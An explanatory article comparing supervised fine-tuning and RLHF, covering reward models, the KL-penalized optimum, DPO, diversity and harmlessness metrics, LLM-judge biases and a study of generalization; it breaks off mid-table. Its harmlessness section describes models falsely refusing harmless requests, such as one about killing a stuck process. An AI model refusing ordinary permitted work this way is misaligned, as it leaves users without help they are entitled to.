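# Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF compared: generalization, diversity and harmlessness

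## What do demonstrations and preference comparisons each teach a language model?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are the two best-known ways of teaching a language model how to behave. In SFT, the model learns to imitate example answers. In RLHF, it writes its own answers, and training pushes it toward those that people would judge better. Chatbot developers usually apply SFT first and then RLHF. Adding RLHF can affect how well good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar requests, how varied the answers stay, and how reliably the model avoids harm.

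Both methods start from a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A base model holds a great deal of knowledge, but it continues text even when a user wants a reply. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. He also shows how the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and an executive order on faith-based organizations, and output scraps of web-page metadata.

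A base model responds to requests with a moral side in the same way. Suppose a user writes that a colleague took credit for her work, and asks for help with a message that will make the colleague feel worthless. The model may continue in the style of a cruel message, an advice column or a forum reply that encourages her, since the web contains all three.

### Imitating an answer

A demonstration is an example answer to a prompt, written by a person or another model. For the request about the colleague, a labeler might write a reply that declines to humiliate anyone, acknowledges that the anger is fair, and drafts a firm message asking for the credit back. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this kind of work and trained its InstructGPT models on the results. The SFT set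 had about 13,000 prompts.

Write x for the prompt, y for the demonstrated answer with tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, and π_θ for the model with parameters θ. SFT minimizes the cross-entropy loss on the answer:

L_SFT(θ) = −Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

At each position, the model receives the prompt and the demonstrated answer so far, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the next token in the demonstration. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The original text-prediction training used the same loss on different data. Developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, as Meta did for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), so that the model learns to write replies rather than requests.

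The sum gives every token the same weight. In the reply about the colleague, the "won't" in "I won't help you hurt her" is one of perhaps two hundred terms and counts no more than a comma. Because probabilities add up to one, raising the probability of the demonstrated answer lowers the combined probability of all the others, but nothing in the data separates a vicious message from a good reply that the labeler happened not to write. How far each falls depends on what the network has learned to treat as similar.

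A model trained on thousands of demonstrations learns the range of what labelers wrote, which varies from one labeler to another. *Llama 2* argues that an SFT model learns from the badly written examples as well as the good ones, and that its performance is limited by the skill of the best annotators. When Meta's team reviewed 180 examples by hand, the SFT model's answers were often competitive with the human-written ones, which suggested that the model was near that limit. The team stopped at 27,540 demonstrations and moved its effort to comparisons. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024 that Lambert describes, used about a million demonstrations, most of them written by stronger models such as GPT-4o, so the limit there is set by those models rather than by human annotators.

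A lower loss does not guarantee better answers. Ouyang and colleagues found that their SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the data, with loss rising on held-out demonstrations. They trained for 16 passes anyway because human ratings kept improving.

### Judging an answer

In a preference comparison, a labeler judges which of two answers to the same prompt is better, without writing an answer. For the request about the colleague, the SFT model might produce one answer that says only "I can't help with that" and another that declines to write the insult but drafts the firm message. The labeler picks the second. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

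These judgments train a reward model, usually a language model whose final layer now produces a single number, the score r(x, y). With y_w for the winning answer and y_l for the losing one, the loss on a pair is:

L_RM = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The reward model's loss is based on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests in which the probability that a judge prefers one item to another depends only on the gap between their scores. The two items are equally likely to be preferred if the gap is 0, while the higher-scoring item has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 2. The loss is 0.13 when the reward model scores the preferred response 2 points above the other, and 2.13 when the order is reversed. Training adjusts the scores to reduce this loss.

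The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove more generally that two reward functions imply the same preferences and the same ideal model if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone. The scale therefore has no zero, and no point on it separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.

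In the comparisons Meta collected to make its model safer, the preferred answer was safe and the other unsafe in 18% of cases, and both were safe in 47%. In the remaining 35% both were unsafe, so even the preferred answer was unsafe. In the example, such a pair might consist of two cruel messages, one a little less vicious. Training on that pair favours milder cruelty, and the pair doesn't include the reply that declines. The reward model can still learn from other pairs to score that reply highly.

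Such pairs are still useful because they show which answer is better, even when both are poor. Lambert reports that the makers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models released in 2025, independently built comparisons by pairing answers from a large model with answers from a tiny one of the same family. The idea is that a model learns more from the contrast between the answers than from the absolute quality of either.

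Which response counts as better depends on the labelers' instructions. Meta collected helpfulness and safety judgments separately and trained a reward model for each, noting that detailed bomb-making instructions could count as helpful while breaking the safety guidelines. A labeler following the helpfulness guidelines might well prefer the cruel message to a refusal, because the user asked for it. The labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Meta's safety reward model scored the labelers' choice higher in 94% of safety pairs where they had marked it "significantly better", but in only 55%, close to chance, where they had marked it negligibly better or were unsure.

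### From scores to behaviour

With a reward model in hand, the reinforcement learning stage needs no more labels. InstructGPT's used 31,000 bare prompts. The model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Early RLHF mostly used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this. A newer algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each answer against others to the same prompt. The quantity to maximize is the expected reward minus a penalty:

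E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

The expectation is over prompts and the model's own answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the model's answers. It is zero when the model matches the reference model π_ref, normally the SFT model, and grows as the two diverge. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the model could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

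This objective has an exact solution, which takes only a few steps to reach. For one prompt, the objective is the average, over the model's answers, of r − β·log(π/π_ref). Dividing by β and flipping the sign turns the task into minimizing the average of log(π/(π_ref·exp(r/β))). The expression π_ref·exp(r/β) is not yet a probability distribution, but it becomes one after division by its sum over all possible answers, Z(x). What remains is the KL divergence between the model and that distribution, minus log Z(x), which the model cannot affect. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are equal. So the ideal model is:

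π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x)

Perfectly optimized RLHF multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes this as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Z(x) is a sum over every possible text and can't be computed in practice, so PPO and GRPO only approximate the solution.

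Some invented numbers make the formula concrete. Suppose the SFT model has just three possible replies to the request about the colleague:

| Reply | SFT model | Reward | Ideal model, β = 1 | Ideal model, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the cruel message | 60% | 0 | 28% | 7% |
| Bare refusal | 30% | 1 | 38% | 27% |
| Declines, drafts a firm message | 10% | 2 | 34% | 66% |

At β = 1, the bare refusal is still the most likely reply, even though the firm draft has a higher reward, because the SFT model favoured the refusal three to one. Halving β makes the firm draft the most likely. Even smaller values put nearly all the probability on the highest-reward reply, which makes the outputs less varied. Two replies with equal rewards keep their relative odds at any β. A reply with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however high its reward. Real models rarely assign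 an exact zero, but a reply that the SFT model would write once in a billion tries is too rare to be sampled and rewarded during training.

### Other uses of the same comparisons

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The model's parameters don't change, but every reply requires generating N answers. Choosing the best of N produces a new distribution of answers, and researchers often give its KL divergence from the original as log N − (N−1)/N, or about 1.84 for N = 16. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula can be far off. In one of its examples, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. A chart that uses the formula to plot reward against distance from the starting model may therefore overstate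 how far best-of-N moves from that model.

Up to the fourth of its successive RLHF versions, Meta also sampled several answers per prompt and fine-tuned on the top-scoring one. It added PPO only after that. The fine-tuning loss is close to that of plain SFT, but the information comes from comparisons. The kind of data and the kind of loss are separate choices, though the usual names for the methods don't distinguish between them.

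Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the solution above to rewrite the reward in terms of the language model's probabilities. It can then train the language model on a fixed set of comparisons, with no separate reward model and no sampling.

DPO in this form is offline training: it learns from answers collected beforehand. PPO and GRPO are online, because they learn from answers that the current model writes. If the model drifts during training toward, say, sarcastic poems about the colleague, an online method will score those poems and adjust the model in response. An offline method gets no feedback on them if its fixed set of pairs contains no such poems. However, the online score is only an estimate from a reward model that may not have been trained on any sarcastic poems. Meta's team found that reward models lose accuracy quickly as the language model changes, and they gathered fresh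 comparisons from the latest version before each new round.

Sampling alone, then, adds no human judgment, and a reward model can only lose information relative to the comparisons it was trained on. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that online and offline preference training arrive at the same result under idealized conditions (exact optimization, and a reward model and a language model that can express the same set of reward functions). Yet in practice online training keeps doing better. The researchers tested several explanations on a summarization task. The best supported, which they call the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, is that on many tasks it is easier to learn to tell good answers from bad than to learn to write good ones. Online training learns to judge answers first, then searches only among language models whose answers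 score well by that judgment.

### What each kind of data leaves out

People also find it easier to judge an answer than to write one, and this is the main argument for collecting comparisons. Few labelers could write an excellent letter to a colleague who has wronged them, but many could pick the better of two. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes RLHF as suited to intuitions that are easy to elicit from people but hard to turn into rules. Tact toward someone who is angry is a fair example. *Llama 2* goes further and credits RLHF with models that write better than their annotators, because people can judge work they could not produce, as art critics do. The comparison is appealing, but it fails when a labeler cannot tell which of two answers is better. The label then reflects something else, such as an answer's length or confidence.

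A comparison also identifies a response to avoid, which a demonstration never does. If the cruel message loses to the firm draft, the preference data include the cruel message, labeled as the loser, while an SFT set built from good examples contains no cruel messages.

But a comparison doesn't record why one answer was preferred. The firm draft is kinder, longer, warmer in tone and more useful than the bare refusal, and the reward model could learn to favor any of these traits. RLHF has a known tendency to produce longer answers. A comparison also covers only two replies. Asking what happened, or suggesting a talk with the manager, might be better than either, but the reward model has to extrapolate to score those replies. A demonstration omits its reasons too, but it contains a complete answer that somebody thought worth giving, while a comparison shows only which answer somebody preferred,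 not whether either was good.

### RLHF on top of SFT

In practice, developers usually apply both methods to the same base model. A model has to produce sensible replies before anyone can usefully compare them, and Lambert writes that modern RLHF-trained models always go through SFT first. The newer 2026 recipes he describes also begin with general SFT, after which developers use heavy reinforcement learning on separate skills and merge the resulting specialist models into one. The starting point matters because the SFT model's probabilities are a multiplying factor in the ideal RLHF solution.

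Most studies therefore compare SFT with SFT plus RLHF. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made this comparison on summaries of Reddit posts. Their SFT model was trained on about 120,000 posts with summaries. Their RLHF model started from it, with β at 0.05, and also used about 64,000 human comparisons. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, also tried DPO and two other offline methods directly on base models, but ran PPO and GRPO only after SFT.

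When the RLHF model in such a study behaves differently, the cause may be the information in the comparisons, the additional training, or the way reinforcement learning uses the reward. Kirk and colleagues included best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model to help separate these causes. This method uses the same reward model but doesn't train the language model further, so a change that appears under RLHF but not under best-of-16 suggests that the optimization is the cause.

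## How are the three outcomes measured, and what makes a comparison fair?

Tasks such as summarizing a Reddit post or replying to an angry user have no answer key, so studies of generalization rely on judgments. The usual measure is the win rate. For each test prompt, a judge compares the model's answer with a reference answer from a person or another model and picks the better one. The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which the judge picks the model's answer. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, and Karouzos and colleagues used GPT-5-nano. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, also count ties in the model's favor, so their figure is how often the model's answer is at least as good as the reference.

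### Generalization

Researchers compute the win rate once on in-distribution prompts, such as new Reddit posts for a model that learned to summarize Reddit posts, and again on out-of-distribution prompts, such as news articles. The generalization gap is the in-distribution score minus the out-of-distribution score. A small gap seems to mean that good behaviour carries over well, but the gap and the out-of-distribution score can rank two models in opposite orders, as in this invented case:

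| Model | In-distribution win rate | Out-of-distribution win rate | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 42% | 8 points |
| B | 75% | 60% | 15 points |

B is the better choice for news summaries, even though A's performance dropped less between the two test sets. The size of the drop doesn't show how well a model performs, since a model that loses every comparison on both sets has a drop of zero.

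The same change in a model's score also moves its win rate by fewer percentage points near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a fall from 95% to 88% is 7 points and corresponds to a drop of 0.95 in the model's score relative to the reference. A fall from 55% to 45% is 10 points but corresponds to a drop of only 0.40.

Part of any gap comes from the test sets themselves, because the new prompts may be harder and their reference answers better. A trained model's gap therefore means little unless it is compared with its base model's gap. Karouzos and colleagues found a gap of 29 points between Reddit and news summaries for the Llama 3.1 8B base model, but under 3 points for the OLMo 3 7B base model.

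In a head-to-head comparison, the judge chooses directly between the two models' answers. If B beats A on 60% of familiar prompts and 66% of unfamiliar ones, B has generalized better than A. This method can reveal differences that are hidden when both models are compared with a strong reference, because if both lose to it almost every time, their win rates are near zero even if one model is clearly better. But a head-to-head win rate doesn't show whether either model's answers are good.

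### Diversity

Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. For per-input diversity, they scored the variety within each set of 16 and averaged the scores. For across-input diversity, they took one answer per prompt and scored the variety of that collection. A model that gives every user the same opening and the same closing offer of help has low across-input diversity, even when the questions differ.

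The simplest scores count wording. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and the older "distinct-n" score divides the number of different n-grams by the total number. Longer texts score lower, because common words recur. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, divide instead by the number of different tokens to expect from a uniform random draw. With N different tokens, C tokens in all and a vocabulary of size V, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) is:

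EAD = N / (V·[1 − ((V−1)/V)^C])

Studies usually average EAD over n-grams of length one to five. The correction is weak for small samples. With a vocabulary of 30,522, sixteen answers of 40 tokens each give C = 640 and an expected count of about 633 distinct tokens, so EAD is nearly the same as the uncorrected score. The expected count also assumes that every token is equally likely, although some words are much more common than others. Liu and colleagues found that EAD stays level as texts get longer in some large collections but falls for Twitter posts.

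The measure of diversity in meaning uses Sentence-BERT, a neural network that turns each text into a vector, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way. The diversity score is 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs of answers.

Researchers measure logical agreement between answers with a natural language inference model, which classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) adds 1 for each contradiction, subtracts 1 for each implication and sums over the pairs. Karouzos and colleagues use an averaged version, 1 − mean(p_implies − p_contradicts), where each p is a probability from the inference model. This score is 0 when all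 the answers imply one another, 1 when they are unrelated, and above 1 when contradictions predominate. A high score may mean that the model gives a range of opinions or that it contradicts itself about facts.

The Vendi score estimates how many different answers a set effectively contains. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start from a table K of similarities between each pair of the n answers, with 1 for identical answers and 0 for wholly dissimilar ones. If λ_1, …, λ_n are the eigenvalues of K/n, then:

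Vendi score = exp(−Σ_i λ_i log λ_i)

The Vendi score is 1 when all n answers are the same and n when they have nothing in common. It also keeps growing where the average dissimilarity levels off. In a large collection split evenly among four unrelated topics, the average dissimilarity is 0.75 and the Vendi score is 4. With eight topics, the average dissimilarity rises only to 0.875, while the Vendi score doubles to 8.

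Suppose a user asks two models what to do about a colleague who took credit for her work, and samples three answers from each. Model X replies "Speak with her privately", "Have a quiet word alone" and "Discuss this behind closed doors". Model Y replies "You should tell your manager", "You should tell your colleague" and "You should tell nobody". Assume that each pair of X's answers has a cosine similarity of 0.9, that each pair of Y's has 0.4, and that the inference model assigns a probability of 1 to each of its verdicts.

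| Measure | Model X: new words, same advice | Model Y: same words, new advice |
|---|---|---|
| Different words ÷ all words | 14/14 = 1.00 | 7/14 = 0.50 |
| Sentence-BERT distance | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Inference-based diversity | 0 | 1.67 |
| Vendi score (maximum 3) | 1.34 | 2.59 |

X is twice as diverse as Y in wording, but by every other measure it gave roughly the same answer three times. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found the same pattern in real models, whose stories became more varied in wording while converging in meaning.

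*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) introduced a test for this problem. Crowd workers wrote sets of replies that all varied in wording, but the content was similar in some sets and different in others. On the dialogue part of that test, Stasaski and Hearst report that distinct-n had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with content diversity. Sentence-BERT reached 0.59 and the best inference-based score reached 0.62, about the same as human ratings at 0.63.

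Even so, *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) advises against using average pairwise distance, the formula behind the usual Sentence-BERT score. The paper tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections with known differences in diversity. The Vendi score did better, though results for individual measures changed with the embedding model. Each collection held 10,000 items, so the ranking may not apply to sets of sixteen long answers. Any errors in Sentence-BERT similarities also affect a Vendi score calculated from them, so agreement between that score and the usual Sentence-BERT score is not independent confirmation.

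Any similarity score needs a baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that language models repeat themselves and one another on open-ended questions. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the baseline was answers to unrelated prompts, whereas answers to the same prompt are alike partly because they share a subject. A study of SFT and RLHF can avoid this problem by comparing both models on the same prompts.

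Diversity also needs a check on quality, since random tokens are extremely diverse. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a measure called effective semantic diversity, which counts only the different answers that pass a quality test. If one model gives 16 different answers of which 4 are usable, its score is 4/16. If another gives 16 usable answers that amount to 6 different ones, its score is 6/16, although its answers are more alike. This score suits a user who wants several good story ideas, but someone worried that a model presents a single view of a contested issue needs to know how much its good answers differ.

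### Harmlessness

Toxicity scores come from a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be abusive, hateful or otherwise offensive. Researchers average the scores or count the texts above a threshold. Karouzos and colleagues use a related measure, the share of answers that OpenAI's moderation service does not flag. Bias tests change only the social group in a sentence or question and compare the results. For example, a test might check whether a model gives "she" a higher probability than "he" after a sentence about a nurse.

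Another measure is the false acceptance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils, such as a request for a message that will make a colleague feel worthless. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it declines, such as a playwright's request for a villain's insult. This rate depends heavily on the test prompts. Few models refuse to give a soup recipe, but many more may refuse to answer "How do I kill a stuck process?" because the word "kill" makes it sound harmful.

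A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others. Polite instructions for poisoning someone contain no abusive language, so they can pass a toxicity test while counting as a false acceptance. A model that refuses every request has no false acceptances but is useless. A model that refuses only the right requests may still be biased, for example by giving men and women different career advice.

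Averaging the two rates hides these differences. A model that refuses every request has a false acceptance rate of 0% and a false refusal rate of 100%. A model that obeys every request has the reverse, and one that decides by coin toss has 50% for both. All three average 50%. Janiak and colleagues combine both rates with a broader harmlessness judgment into one safety score, so readers need the components to interpret it. They also measure whether a refusal offers a constructive alternative, which none of the four covers. An example is replying with a firm message asking for the credit back instead of "I can't help with that".

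### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To attribute a difference to the training method, researchers have to hold fixed the base model, the prompts, the source and quality of the answers, the amount of data, the presence of safety examples, the sampling temperature and the length of the answers.

Base models differ in knowledge and behavior before fine-tuning, so comparing one company's SFT model with another's RLHF model partly compares their pretraining. Shypula and colleagues therefore group models by shared base model. In their Llama 2 group, however, the SFT model comes from the Tülu project and the PPO model from Meta, and the two developers used different data.

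Differences in training prompts can make a comparison unfair. Reinforcement learning needs no written answers, so developers can easily use a wider range of prompts for it than they did for SFT. A test set that is new to the SFT model may then resemble prompts the RLHF model was trained on, and the RLHF model's advantage would look like better generalization. Test questions can also leak into training data. In their study of diversity, Karouzos and colleagues searched the training data for 13-token sequences that also appeared in their tests, and found elevated overlap, between 7% and 30%, for six of the fifteen tasks.

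The source of the training answers can matter more than the method. In Karouzos and colleagues' summarization test, two Llama 3.1 8B models had ordinary SFT on news articles. The one trained on the original summaries had a 55% win rate, and the one trained on summaries from a larger model had 83%. If only a preference-trained model had received the better summaries, the 28-point difference would have looked like a benefit of preference training. The source also affects diversity, because a single teacher model supplies a narrower range of styles than many human writers do.

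Researchers would have to match the amounts of data to rule out the effect of RLHF's additional training. This is awkward because a demonstration takes a labeler longer to produce than a comparison, and matching by number of labels, hours of work or number of tokens can require different amounts of data. A useful control is to fine-tune on the winning answers from the comparisons, so that both methods have the same prompts and good answers, and only preference training also has the losing answers.

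Two models can differ in harmlessness just because only one was trained on safety examples. Janiak and colleagues trained their SFT model on general instructions, but trained the preference-trained models on a mixture of general and safety data. If the SFT model complies with more harmful requests, either the missing safety data or the training method could be the cause.

Temperature controls how random a model's sampling is. At temperature T, a token with probability p gets a new probability proportional to p^(1/T). At T = 0.5, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 78%, 20% and 2%. Sampling the RLHF model at 0.5 and the SFT model at 1 would therefore make RLHF look less diverse even if the two models were identical. Using the same temperature for both can still be unfair, because a temperature that suits one model can make the other incoherent, which raises its diversity score and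 lowers its win rate. Testing each model at several temperatures, as Shypula and colleagues did, shows whether a difference holds across settings.

RLHF tends to lengthen answers, and length affects the scores for all three outcomes. Longer answers often win comparisons, and they contain more text that a toxicity classifier could flag. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) reports that most diversity measures give higher scores to short texts, while at least one gives higher scores to long ones. It proposes ranking each text only against others of the same length.

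### The reliability of model judges

Language models do most of the judging in these studies because human annotation is slow and expensive. Their agreement with people varies. On helpfulness, Karouzos and colleagues found 62–80% agreement between their judge and human annotators, who agreed with one another 69–77% of the time. On safety, Janiak and colleagues report 98.4% agreement for their judge, Llama 3.1 70B.

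Judges agree with humans more easily when most cases are obvious. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on mostly ordinary requests in seven languages. On safety, the annotators called 94.6% of pairs of answers a tie, so the researchers used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives rare verdicts as much weight as common ones. Always answering "tie" scored 39. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 46, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 32. A judge may recognize compliance with a plainly harmful request and still be poor at noticing which of two acceptable answers is slightly safer.

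Length bias is a persistent problem with LLM judges. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found that the longer summary won 74% of decided pairs, and 57% after they held all summaries to a fixed length budget. Some of that drop may reflect a real difference in quality, since a longer summary can include more of the article. But when Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges with people on the same pairs, ten of the twelve judges favoured longer answers more often than the people did.

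Judges are also sensitive to the order of the answers. When Zarei and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries of similar length, judges reversed their verdict by choosing the same position again in up to 53% of pairs. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found a rate of 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on one set of long answers. Randomizing the order stops this from favouring either model but pulls every win rate toward 50%. For example, if a model wins 80% of the comparisons that the judge decides on quality, and position decides 20% of familiar cases and 50% of unfamiliar ones, the measured win rates are 74% and 65%. This is a 9-point generalization gap with no change in the model's quality.

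Mikhailov and colleagues found another bias. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge favoured answers from its own family more than people did. This could unfairly favour SFT when the demonstrations come from a model in the judge's family. A judge can also give so many answers the top score that its ratings don't distinguish between them. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) asked a model to rate 100 stories by people and 100 by AI. The model gave every AI story full marks for creativity, while human readers rated the two groups about equally creative.

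A win rate also doesn't measure diversity. The judge sees one answer from a model at a time, so a model that writes the same excellent story for every user can win every comparison. Karouzos and colleagues recorded win rates above 97% over the base model for story-writing models whose outputs had become much more alike.

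## What did the first controlled study of generalization and diversity find?

Before 2023, most researchers who used RLHF tested their models on the same kind of prompt they had trained on. An OpenAI project had trained a model on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on news articles, but did not establish which stage of training had helped. A few papers had reported that RLHF made wording less varied. Kirk and colleagues measured both generalization and diversity for SFT and RLHF. In a paper published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024, they concluded that RLHF generalizes better than SFT, especially to very unfamiliar prompts, but substantially reduces diversity.

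### The test sets

The main experiments used LLaMA 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. For summarization, the researchers trained on Reddit posts, then tested on other Reddit posts and on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. To save computation, they left the first 80% of the network's layers unchanged. They chose the learning rates using only Reddit posts, so no method was tuned on news. GPT-4 compared each summary with one a person had written.

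The instruction-following experiments used ready-made LLaMA 7B models from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a toolkit for low-cost experiments on preference training. The SFT model was trained on 10,000 instructions with answers by text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. The RLHF model started from the SFT model. Its reward model was trained on human comparisons of answers to a second set of 10,000 instructions, and PPO used 20,000 more instructions without answers.

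Kirk and colleagues generated new instructions of the same kind as those used in training for the in-distribution test. For the first out-of-distribution test, they used AlpacaEval, whose 805 instructions come from public collections and include a request for help with neater handwriting. For the second, they built Sequential Instructions, a set of requests with several linked steps, such as summarizing the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today. In all three tests, GPT-4 compared the model's answer with one from text-davinci-003.

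On both tasks, the researchers also tested best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model. RLHF had a higher win rate than SFT on all five test sets, but its generalization gap was clearly smaller on only one of the three shifts:

| Trained on | Tested on | Higher win rate on the new prompts | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | News articles | RLHF | Similar for both |
| AlpacaFarm instructions | AlpacaEval | RLHF | Similar for both |
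| AlpacaFarm instructions | Sequential Instructions | RLHF | Much smaller for RLHF |

### How much better did RLHF generalize?

In the summarization task, every method did worse on news articles than on Reddit posts, by a similar amount. Best-of-16 had the highest win rate on both test sets, ahead of RLHF, but its generalization gap was the same as SFT's. To explain this, Kirk and colleagues tested the reward model separately and found that it picked the summary people preferred in 75.8% of Reddit pairs and 71.6% of news pairs. Human annotators also agree less often about news summaries (about 66% of the time, compared with 70% for Reddit), so the reward model may have generalized to news with almost no loss. In that case, best-of-16 did worse on news because the SFT model wrote worse candidates for the reward model to choose from.

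On AlpacaEval, the gaps were again about the same, but in a head-to-head comparison, RLHF's win rate over SFT was about 3.5 percentage points higher than on the familiar instructions. Best-of-16 gained about as much. Dubois and colleagues report a standard error of about 1.8 points for a win rate near 50% on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. If the familiar test set was about as large, the standard error of the difference between the two win rates would be up to 2.5 points, so a gain of 3.5 could be chance.

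The clearest evidence that RLHF generalizes better therefore comes from Sequential Instructions. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage grows as prompts become less familiar, which could explain why RLHF models do so well with real users, whose requests often differ from the training data. However, Sequential Instructions differ from the training prompts specifically in asking for several things at once. Answers to them probably need to be longer, and RLHF had made the model's answers longer.

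Dubois and colleagues measured an average answer of 278 characters from the SFT model, or roughly 50 words, and 637 characters after PPO. It is hard to summarize the Cold War, explain its outcome and discuss its significance in 50 words. When Kirk and colleagues had text-davinci-003 generate the sequential tasks, they asked for tasks with answers under 100 words, or roughly 600 characters. The RLHF model's answers were usually close to that limit, while the SFT model's were about half that length. Longer answers may therefore have helped more on this test than on the others. That would benefit a user who wants all three parts, but it wouldn't show that RLHF handles every kind of unfamiliar prompt better. A test that held length fixed, or that used unfamiliar requests with short answers, could show whether the advantage came from length or from better generalization.

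The additional training data seem a less likely explanation for RLHF's higher win rates. The RLHF model's training used 40,000 instructions in all, compared with 10,000 for SFT. But when Dubois and colleagues compared models with text-davinci-003 on the AlpacaEval instructions, using human judges, more demonstrations did not help:

| Training | Win rate with human judges |
|---|---|
| SFT on 10,000 demonstrations | 44.3% |
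| SFT on 52,000 demonstrations | 40.7% |
| SFT on 10,000 demonstrations, then on the winning answers from comparisons | 37.9% |
| SFT on 10,000 demonstrations, then PPO | 55.1% |

The model trained on winning answers did no better than the original SFT model, so the extra good answers can't explain PPO's gain. Length may explain some of it, since the crowdworkers tended to prefer longer answers. The reward model was also trained on crowdworkers' comparisons, so PPO trained the model toward preferences like those of its judges.

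Kirk and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion than in their abstract. They call the results "mixed" for measures that take in-distribution performance into account, and write that RLHF generalized about as well as SFT or slightly worse on the easier shifts. Together, the main experiments support the claim that an RLHF model answers unfamiliar prompts better than the SFT model it started from. On news articles and AlpacaEval, this was mostly because it also answered familiar prompts better.

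### Did the result hold for other models?

Kirk and colleagues repeated the summarization experiment with OPT, an older family of base models from Meta, in five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They split the Reddit data in three ways instead of switching to news. They trained on short posts and tested on long ones, trained on posts with more negative sentiment and tested on more positive ones, and trained on the r/relationships forum and tested on other forums.

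Averaged over these splits, the largest RLHF model beat the largest SFT model on both familiar and unfamiliar posts, and best-of-64 beat both models. RLHF's generalization gap also shrank as the models grew. But two of the three splits were easy, since SFT had a negligible gap on new forums and on more positive posts. Only the change in length caused much of a decline for SFT.

The scores in these experiments came from a separate reward model, trained on comparisons from all the Reddit data. They are weaker evidence than GPT-4's judgments because they can favor RLHF and best-of-N over SFT. Unlike SFT, those two methods select for a high reward-model score, and two reward models trained on overlapping comparisons can share mistakes. For example, if both overrate summaries that mention every detail, RLHF will learn to write such summaries and the second reward model will score them highly.

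### Did people agree with GPT-4?

Kirk and colleagues first tested GPT-4 as a judge of summaries on comparisons that people had already labeled. It agreed with the labels 71.7% of the time for Reddit posts and 65.5% for news, about as often as human annotators agreed with one another. Then, in a smaller check on the study's own models, two people and GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with the human-written references for 25 Reddit posts and 25 news articles.

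| | Reddit, RLHF | Reddit, SFT | News, RLHF | News, SFT |
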